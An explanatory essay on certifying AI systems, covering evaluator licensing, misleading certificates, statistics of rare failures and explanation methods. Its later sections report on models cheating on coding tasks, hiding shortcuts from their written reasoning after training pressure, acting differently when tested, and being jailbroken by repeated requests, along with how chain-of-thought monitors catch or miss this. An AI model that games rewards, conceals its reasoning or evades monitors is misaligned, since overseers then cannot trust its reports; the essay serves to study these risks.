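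In June, Anthropic called for compulsory outside evaluation in its policy framework and suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators. But on 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licensing, evaluations could start sooner because no agency would first have to write criteria or examine applicants, but nobody would have the power to disqualify a bad evaluator.

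### Better certifiers, or only more credible ones?

Designation can keep out plainly unsuitable certifiers. An agency that checks applications can turn away a firm with no AI specialists, or one that a developer secretly controls. Existing schemes often lack even this check. For instance, the start-up behind AIUC-1 accredits the auditors for its own certificate.

Keeping a certifier honest after it has been designated is harder, and depends on how much it would lose if the designation were removed. Suppose a certifier could earn an extra $400,000 by going easy on its clients for a year. If losing its designation would cost it $5 million in future business, leniency pays only when the chance of removal is below 8 per cent. If few buyers care about designation, and losing it would cost only $500,000, leniency pays whenever that chance is below 80 per cent. California's voluntary scheme seems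 closer to the second case, at least at first. A law that forced companies to hire designated certifiers would make each designation far more valuable.

Requiring certification by law creates a problem while there are few certifiers. If the government licensed three certifiers and one of them assessed half the leading developers, revoking its license would leave those developers without the assessor the law required them to have, so officials might tolerate its poor work instead.

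The threat of removal also does little if officials never learn about bad work. A California IVO must report each year on its methods, application details, and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report how many systems it assessed, what it found, or what those systems later did. The agency can consider false statements in an audit report, but the law doesn't require IVOs to submit those reports to it, so somebody else would usually have to notice the problem and complain.

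California's law, as it stands, is far from Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which regulators keep their licences by producing good results. It judges IVOs mostly by their expertise and conduct. Those are sensible things to check, but an honest, well-qualified IVO could still use a test that misses the danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, a problem that issuing licences cannot fix.

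So California's designation will probably raise the credibility of IVOs more than their quality, at least in the early years. That could do harm, just as a garage that passes four bad cars in ten misleads more buyers if the state has put it on an official list. The agency's disclaimer may not help much, because it concerns AI systems and will appear on a government website. A company could still truthfully advertise that a "state-designated" organisation had assessed its chatbot, and few customers would look for the disclaimer.

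The agency has until 2028 to do better, and the law sets only the minimum that it must consider. It could ask IVOs for their results as well as their methods, or have two of them assess the same system independently. If one found a serious danger and the other found none, the agency would have a reason to investigate before a customer was harmed.

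## The case that certificates would mislead the public

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT's Miranda Bogen and two co-authors published it six days after Governor Newsom signed California's new laws. Bogen called the laws a first step.

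Bogen called outside testing "a critical piece of the puzzle" in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). But the sceptics worry that if tests of AI don't yet measure what their designers intend, a certificate would give buyers unfounded confidence, and the company would benefit from that confidence however good its product is.

### What the mark would rest on

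The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that assessors can't easily foresee how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The assessor of a general-purpose chatbot therefore has to pick a few things to test out of thousands, and a simple mark doesn't show which ones were tested. For example, a chatbot might answer 96 per cent of medical exam questions correctly but do badly with patients who leave out their most important symptom. A label saying "Certified for medical accuracy" would mislead those patients, even if it accurately reflected the exam score.

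People who work on AI assessment have doubts too. For *Going pro?*, a joint study by CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of assessing AI, writing standards or training assessors. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors should check companies' claims about performance and risk, and that they need to understand technology, law and risk management. They disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs to know and how to apply it.

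They were also divided about standards. Some wanted standards to make assessments more consistent. Others said that in practice standards often limit an assessment and its results. An assessor with 50 controls to check may have no time to follow up a strange answer that none of them covers.

One proposed remedy is to certify the assessors themselves, as medicine and law do. The interviewees supported the idea but disagreed about who should do the certifying, and some warned that it might not standardize practices enough to make them more effective. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but the interviewees' doubts deserve some weight because many of them work in a field that would grow if certification spread.

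Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Newsom has asked a group of experts whether California should define an adequate AI audit. Until someone sets a definition, companies can call very different amounts of work an audit.

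### Who gains from a weak scheme?

A company can show even an uninformative certificate to customers, investors and perhaps a court. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warns of "regulatory moats", requirements that protect established companies from new rivals. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford a $200,000 assessment, but the cost could keep a five-person start-up out of the market.

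CDT also notes that most of the industry's proposals concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A developer could earn a certificate because its model refuses to help with biological weapons, even though the same model unfairly rejects disabled people when employers use it to screen job applicants.

CDT lists eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. In the interview, Bogen emphasised that tests need to be accompanied by measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults, and clear responsibilities. Without these, she said, evaluations could end up as a "checkbox exercise". Some respondents to a US government consultation similarly warned about rote checklists and capture by industry, according to *AI System Evaluations* from NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

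CDT's main example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that an employer must publish an audit of the tool's effects by race and gender, and tell job seekers that it uses the tool. The audit does not have to examine how the tool affects older or disabled applicants, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

The law also sets no pass mark, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out. Suppose a tool recommends 50 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women. The women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, and US guidelines treat anything below 80 per cent as a sign of possible discrimination. The employer can publish these figures, keep using the tool and still comply with the audit law. It could then truthfully tell applicants that an independent auditor had examined the tool. Other laws might still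 punish the discrimination, but only if somebody complained.

Job seekers may never see the figures. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that students trained to look for the published audits struggled to find them. Employers also have some freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. CDT concludes that the law seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. A certificate with a pass mark would avoid one of these faults but could still cover too little.

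### How people read a certificate

The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit commissioned a research company, Thinks Insight & Strategy, to find out how to talk to the public about checks on AI. For the resulting study, *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), 35 people from across the UK each took part in two online focus groups, a week apart. The researchers chose them for a spread of ages, incomes, ethnic groups and attitudes to technology. The first session covered AI and trust in general. In the second, participants discussed four uses of AI with different levels of risk, and what they thought of certification.

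For most participants, knowing that an AI product was certified was enough to build trust. They wanted the certificate to come from an expert, independent organisation, but had little interest in the details of the checks.

Certification mattered less for products that worried participants very little or a great deal. Participants were happy to unlock a phone with their face whether or not anyone had checked the system. Knowing about checks did not overcome their worries about self-driving cars, and many wanted to see other people use such products first.

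Some participants thought the padlock that browsers show beside a web address meant that somebody had checked the site and approved it as safe. It means only that the connection is encrypted, so a fraudulent shop can have one too. People could easily make a similar mistake with a chatbot "certified for data security" and take the label as a judgement of its advice.

People might also overlook what a certificate leaves out. Most participants did not know that AI could be biased and struggled to see how it could treat job applicants unfairly. They would probably not notice if a certificate for a hiring tool didn't mention fairness.

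The report concludes that the public want "shortcuts, rather than the details" and that certification works well as one. A sceptic would see the same evidence as a warning, because people who don't want the details can't tell a strict certificate from a lax one. The study had only 35 participants, too few to show how common these reactions are. It also recorded what people said in a discussion, and they might behave differently when choosing a product.

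### The seal that bad websites wanted

Websites provide better evidence of what happens when a seal is easy to get. In the late 1990s American organisations began to sell privacy seals that sites could display on their registration and payment pages. The best-known organisation was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on Microsoft's and eBay's sites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals.

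Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site's registration form a different email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned those computers for spyware. The study covered about half a million of the most popular sites.

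| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The link remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with registration forms or downloads, which have more ways to be untrustworthy.

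The seal attracted these sites rather than making them worse, because a lax seal appeals to the sellers who need it most. Suppose 900 online shops are honest and 100 are dishonest. Most honest shops already have a good name and see little reason to pay for a seal, so only 45 apply. Dishonest shops gain more from looking respectable, and 20 of them apply. If the certifier approves everyone, 31 per cent of the shops with a seal (20 of 65) are dishonest, compared with 9 per cent of those without one.

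If the certifier catches 15 of the 20 dishonest applicants, 10 per cent of the shops with a seal are dishonest, the same share as among shops without one. Buyers then learn nothing from the seal, even though the certifier has rejected three quarters of the dishonest applicants. If it catches 18, the share among shops with a seal falls to 4 per cent, and buyers have a reason to look for the seal.

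TRUSTe does not seem to have caught many untrustworthy members. Edelman found that it relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. After a tester gave an email address to Maxmoolah, a member that offered "free" gifts, the address received 485 messages in a week.

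TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that its process was rigorous, that 12 per cent of applicants failed, and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It also said that two of the sites Edelman had criticised, including Maxmoolah, no longer held certificates, and Edelman (2006) accepted this. TRUSTe's figures suggest that it did some checking, but they don't show that the sites it approved were safer than others.

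A more serious limitation is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for excessive email and unwanted software. TRUSTe mostly required sites to say what they did with personal data, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. The study is therefore a poor test of whether TRUSTe applied its own rules correctly, but a better one of what visitors got if they took the seal as a general sign of a decent business, as Edelman thinks they did. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

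Edelman suggests that sites keep paying for a bad seal because many users are slow to learn to ignore it, so the good reputation of its first members helps to sell it to worse ones. Of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998, none was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. By January 2006, 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 certified sites were. (This includes less popular sites, so it is lower than the 5.4 per cent in the table.) Meanwhile, the seals had helped the industry to argue against regulation. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy rules.

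BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully, and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. Its members did better than other sites, though only three of the 287 were bad, so the difference could be due to chance. But the checks were slow and applicants had to queue. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants.

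AI certificates need not repeat TRUSTe's mistakes. AIUC-1 includes quarterly tests, so it relies much less on what applicants say about themselves. Researchers could use Edelman's method to measure whether those tests are strict enough, by giving the same problems to 200 certified and 200 uncertified customer-service agents and counting the failures.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of certification reply that the public has to rely on something in the meantime. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked. A limited outside test can improve on that if its limits are clear.

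The British focus groups support this reply too. Participants judged uncertified products by the brand, by what friends used, and by whether a website looked well made, rather than examining them with special care. A chatbot from a famous company with an elegant app would pass these checks, however bad its advice. A certificate only has to be a better guide than a logo and good design, which is much easier than guaranteeing safety.

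The sceptics' evidence is also stronger against some kinds of certificate than others. Visitors trusted TRUSTe's seal for things it had never covered, but a certificate that names what the assessor tested is harder to misread than a general mark of "safe AI". Groves and colleagues likewise think a single standard can hardly support a judgement on a whole AI system, and recommend separate standards for particular types and uses.

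### Two certificates for one chatbot

Imagine that a bank offers a chatbot called Marlow to customers with debts. A misleading certificate might read:

> Certified Safe AI. Experts have independently tested Marlow against leading international standards. You can trust its advice.

The bank could defend most of this certificate, but nothing in it supports the last sentence. The "standards" might include ISO/IEC 42001, which covers only the bank's management of AI, and the tests might have covered only leaks of personal data. "Independently" may mean that the bank hired an outside firm. Groves and colleagues call this "second-party" assurance and reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company, but they note that people sometimes call both independent. The certificate gives no version or date, so the bank could replace the model next week and keep the same wording.

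A defensible certificate for the same chatbot is longer and less flattering:

> Marlow 4.2's English web chat met our standard for common debt questions on 23 October 2026. We asked 600 questions through ordinary customer accounts, and debt advisers judged 21 answers (3.5 per cent) wrong in ways that could cost a customer money. Allowing for chance, the true rate for questions like these is probably between 2 and 5 per cent. Our standard allows up to 6 per cent. We did not test advice about tax, pensions or investments. We also did not test answers in other languages, the security of customers' data, or whether Marlow treats some groups of customers worse than others. The bank paid for this work but did not see the questions beforehand. The certificate ends on 31 January 2027, or as soon as the bank changes the model, its instructions or its filters. Our website has the full results and a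 form for reporting wrong answers.

Another tester could repeat this work and prove the certificate wrong, which would be impossible if it only said "safe". But if customers are like the people in the British focus groups, few would read it. They would need a version short enough to fit beside the chat window, such as "Tested on common debt questions, October 2026. About 1 answer in 30 was wrong." Even then, they couldn't tell whether that error rate is good without knowing how often human advisers make such mistakes.

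A narrow certificate can also mislead by covering only the tasks a system does well. If Marlow handles simple debt questions well but gives dangerous advice to people facing eviction, the bank will prefer a certificate that covers only the simple debt questions. The certifier would therefore have to set a minimum scope based on what customers ask, and refuse to certify anything narrower.

The bank may not want the honest wording. "About 1 answer in 30 was wrong" looks bad next to a rival's "Certified Safe AI", even if the rival's chatbot makes twice as many mistakes. A certifier can control the wording of its own mark, but it can't stop a competitor from selling a vaguer one. Regulators would have to do that by treating "safe AI" as an advertising claim and making companies prove it.

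## Can behaviour be certified without being explained?

The honest certificate for Marlow, the imaginary debt chatbot, showed that 21 of its 600 answers were wrong, but not why. A customer with a common debt question can manage without knowing why, because the testers asked many questions like it. If the question is unusual, the customer needs some reason to think the test result applies to it too, and an explanation of how the chatbot reaches its answers could provide one.

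### From tested cases to untested ones

Engineers who crash a child seat at 35 miles an hour don't need to crash another at 34. They know that the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a crash at 30 has only about 73 per cent of the energy of one at 35. They also understand how the harness and shell carry the load. A seat that survives the faster frontal crash should therefore survive a slower one. Engineers also know from this that the result doesn't apply to a crash from the side, which loads different parts of the seat and needs its own test.

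Nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model. Its developers trained it rather than designing it part by part. They adjusted billions of numbers until it produced the kind of text they wanted, and nobody can say what most of those numbers do. A model's success on one question can therefore be poor evidence that it will succeed on another that looks almost the same.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school arithmetic problems, made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and gave them to three small models. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and two sevenths of the golf balls are blue. The correct number of blue golf balls is 24, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 12. About 82 per cent of the model's failures on this problem came from versions with the fraction 2/7, while other fractions rarely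 caused errors. The model answered each version several times and the researchers marked only its most common answer, so these failures were not random slips.

A tester who had tried halves, thirds and quarters would have had no reason to expect this. Someone who could explain the fault could predict which other sums it affects. Similarly, if 17 of Marlow's 21 mistakes came from treating a couple's joint debt as one person's, the certifier could expect trouble with every question about joint debts, including those nobody had asked, and could be more confident about its answers to other questions.

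### What a clean test supports

Without an explanation of a system's behaviour, a certifier has to rely on black-box testing, which means judging the system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. The certificate can then claim no more than the test results statistically support.

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 1,000. The chance that any one conversation goes well is 0.999, so the chance that 3,000 independent conversations all go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 per cent. A tester who sees 3,000 clean conversations can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For any large number of clean trials, *n*, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and comes from the 1-in-20 chance of being wrong.)

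| Clean conversations in the test | Failure rate the test cannot rule out | Failures a day at that rate, with a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits. The chatbot might do far better, but a certifier can't promise that it will. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, large-scale use can make even improbable events nearly certain. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that two models with similar scores on ordinary tests can have such different failure rates that one would produce ten times as many failures in use.

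Software can hold 3 million conversations with a chatbot, but judging them at five minutes each would take a person 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work. A certifier would have to let another AI model do most of the marking, and that model's mistakes would change the result. If it misses half of all failures, a test of 3,000 conversations with no recorded failure would show only that the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 500. If it wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, a test of 3 million would leave staff with about 3,000 false alarms to check.

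### Unusual and hostile users

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials. A tester might write 30 questions about debt and ask each of them 100 times. If the chatbot's success depends mainly on the question, the tester has learned about 30 cases, not 3,000, and the limit is closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Testers tend to write clear questions in full sentences, but a customer might paste in half a court letter, switch languages, or mention in the ninth message that the bailiffs are at the door. If such conversations make up 1 per cent of real use and the testers include none, the chatbot could fail every one of them and still pass the test. The result also doesn't apply to real use if the model detects the test and behaves differently in it.

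Hostile users break this assumption by searching for requests that work. A failure rate of one in a million across ordinary conversations offers little protection once somebody has posted the successful wording online. Attackers can also repeat a request that has failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that requests a model usually refuses can still produce useful instructions if somebody sends them often enough.

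### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this pattern to forecast failures. For each test request, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model had refused when asked once. They then worked out how quickly the risk rose among the ten riskiest requests, and extended that trend to estimate how risky the worst request from a much larger group of users would be.

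One method uses 900 test requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. In tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That helps a developer decide whether a model needs more work, but it is too imprecise for most certificates, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could mean anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

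Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 per cent would take some 10 million runs with random testing. Kim, Gu and colleagues used a method that needs fewer. It learns which versions of a problem cause most failures, tests those more often, and gives each of those tests less weight in the final estimate to compensate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise result. But it has to find some failures before it can learn from them, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare. They also knew the right answer to every sum, whereas someone testing debt advice often would not know the right answer.

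*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) amplifies failures so that there are more to study, and produced estimates close to the true rates down to a few failures in 100,000. Ordinary sampling with the same effort found no failures for most of the targets. The estimates were less reliable when the amplified failures did not include the kinds that occurred in the target model. Such methods can measure a rare failure with reasonable effort if it resembles known ones, but they may miss a new kind.

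### Ranking two products is cheaper

A certifier needs far fewer tests to show that one product fails less often than another. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent. If those are the true rates, a certifier needs about 340 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and would expect to see about 3 cases of cheating from Astra and 14 from Fable.

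The closer two systems' failure rates are, the more runs it takes to tell them apart. To distinguish a rate of 0.8 per cent from one of 1 per cent with the same reliability, the tester would need about 35,000 runs of each system. Even so, tests can distinguish products that look equally good. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared two models that both solved more than 99.9 per cent of the versions of one problem, and found that one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

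Comparative testing is therefore easier to apply to AI than certification, at least statistically. Flawed questions may also distort a ranking less than a certification, because both products answer the same questions. But one debt chatbot could score clearly better than another even if both give dangerous advice.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

More trials make a measurement more precise, but the test might still measure the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect two kinds of validity. Construct validity means that a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Ecological validity means that the test situation resembles real use.

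If a safety test counts only how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, a chatbot that refuses every difficult question would get a perfect score while leaving people without help. The definition of failure can also change how models compare. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the gap between models depended on whether the researchers counted only the clearest failures or also counted gibberish and other responses that lacked a refusal.

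*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that existing methods, including attempts to break a system and audits of individual cases, fall far short of systematic assessment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged in an early account of its work that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe. That is a good reason not to certify "safety", but less of an obstacle to certifying a narrow claim. For example, debt advisers can judge whether a chatbot's answer about court fees is right without being able to explain how the chatbot produced it.

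### Asking the model to explain itself

A certifier who wants an explanation could ask the model for one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's behaviour in similar cases, as a certifier would need them to.

Researchers gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar person, such as an older patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, mostly about health, money and work, and five models made the predictions.

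They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations from all 18 models contained information about how the models decided.

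But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A certifier checking for bias would have found nothing wrong with the explanation. (Misleading explanations were not usually about sex or race, however. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education caused more of them.)

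Researchers disagree about whether models have any information about themselves that an outsider could not work out. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were slightly more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that leading models have some private access to their own behaviour, though it varies between models and tasks.

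*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment behind claims that models can introspect. In one, models had to predict labels based on their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input text did equally well, so the models might have been relying on the text too. In the other, models had to detect whether researchers had tampered with their internal states. They couldn't reliably distinguish tampering from a change to the input, which suggests that they detected something unusual but couldn't identify its source. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

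A certifier doesn't have to settle this dispute, because an explanation that improves predictions is useful wherever it comes from. The certifier could run Mayne and colleagues' test on Marlow, with debt advisers making the predictions. But so far the method works best on questions with two possible answers, not on long conversations, and it measures how well explanations work on average. The researchers warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

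Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that such requests can make models less accurate, and recommends against relying on a single run. A bank's customers don't ask Marlow to justify its answers, so testers would have to check that it gives the same answers with and without a request for an explanation.

### Reading the model's working

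Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal faults that the answer hides. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used one model to detect when another cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results, even though it was weaker than the model it was checking.

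The reasoning a model gives may also omit what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) described tests of this. In such experiments, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the model's answer changes to match it. If it does, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models*, models acknowledged using the hints in only a minority of cases. The overview compares this with experiments from 1977 in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones.

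Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes a particular test but otherwise doesn't work.

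Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

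This could fool a certifier. Suppose, for example, that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and hidden 11. By the end there would be 126, of which it would mention 80 and hide 46. A certifier who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall from 89 to 80 and think the model had improved. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

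Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to such pressure in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. A tester who reads only the finished model's reasoning can't tell whether this has happened, so a certifier who relies on that reasoning would also need the training records.

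In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If Marlow's reasoning shows it guessing at a court fee, the certifier has found a fault, but the certifier still has to check the answer when the reasoning looks sound.

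### Scoring the inputs

Well-known tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. LIME makes many small changes to a case, records how the system's answers change, and fits a simple formula to the results. For a refused car loan, it might show that the applicant's high card debt counted heavily against her and her short time in her job counted slightly.

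A certifier can check the reason a bank gives for refusing credit by running an altered copy of the application through the bank's scoring model. If the bank blames card debt, the certifier can lower the debt and keep everything else the same. If the decision doesn't change even when the debt is zero, the bank probably gave the wrong reason. A certifier with access to the model could check thousands of applications this way without understanding how the model works internally.

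The simple formula can also mislead. Mayne and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP assume each input adds to or subtracts from the result separately. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have both high debts and a new job. The tool might attribute a refusal partly to each, and a reader could wrongly conclude that high debts count against every applicant. Researchers have built versions that allow for such combinations, but these versions have more possibilities to check.

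A chatbot is harder to examine in this way than a loan form with 30 boxes. Removing a word from a question can leave nonsense that no customer would type, and the chatbot's answer is then weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises methods that judge explanations by removing words, partly because models can give different answers to the same question.

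The arithmetic experiments show how testers who control every detail of a test can find the inputs that cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the models on every version of a problem, then looked for names and numbers the failures had in common. On one problem, about 81 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions in which a particular number was 35. The model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. A tester can learn from this which untested calculations to distrust, but not why the model gets this one wrong or whether it would make the same mistake when calculating a bill.

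### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It could in principle give a certifier something like the engineer's knowledge of a car seat. If researchers could identify the mechanism Marlow uses to calculate repayments, they could predict where it would fail without trying every combination of debt and interest rate.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a good reason to examine a model's internal activity instead of asking the model about it. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight models and asked each whether anything had changed. None did better than chance, although their internal activity contained all the information needed to answer. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer differed slightly between altered and unaltered runs. Given one run of each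 kind, one could use its confidence to pick out the altered run about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

Other researchers have had more success with models' reports about themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the changes caused the model's reports. Engineers test car seats in a similar way when they loosen one strap and repeat the crash. Changing one thing and watching the result gives stronger evidence of a cause than noticing that two things tend to occur together.

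But in these experiments the researchers made the changes themselves, so they knew what to look for. Nobody plants the fault that makes a chatbot give bad advice about an eviction, so an examiner may not know what to look for. A signal inside the model may also reflect only the words of the question. Singh and colleagues' work suggests checking whether a tool that reads only the text can do as well as one that reads the model's internal activity.

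For now, a certifier could use interpretability to investigate a specific suspicion. If Marlow gives worse answers to customers with foreign names, researchers might find an internal signal linked to the names, suppress it and see whether the answers improve. But they can't yet explain a chatbot fully enough for a certifier to skip testing, and none of the experiments above comes close to that.

### Medicines that nobody can fully explain

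One reply is that people already rely on products whose workings are partly unknown. Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Regulators approve medicines mainly because trials show that the benefits outweigh the known harms. On this view, a certifier should judge a chatbot by its results too.

The comparison holds for the statistics, since drug researchers use the same 3/*n* rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that planned to include 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could have been 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harm in a trial does not prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how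 thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. The same questions apply to a chatbot test that finds no harm.

Drug researchers also keep studying a product after it goes on sale. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* describes a plan to follow 20,000 patients. An earlier study had found adverse reactions in 0.079 per cent of patients, so about 3,800 would have been enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Following 20,000 lets researchers estimate the rate more precisely and look for rarer problems. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) similarly calls for AI companies to be responsible throughout their systems' lives, not only before release, for showing that the systems work as claimed.

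In some ways, AI systems are easier to test than drugs. A tester can restart a conversation and change one word, but researchers can't give a patient two drugs from exactly the same starting point. Testers can also run millions of conversations without harming anyone, whereas a drug trial puts every participant at risk.

The comparison with medicines is weaker for untested cases. Even if nobody knows how a medicine relieves an illness, scientists usually know its chemical structure, how long it stays in the blood and how its effects change with the dose. They also know a lot about the human body. This partial explanation helps them extend trial results from a few thousand patients to millions.

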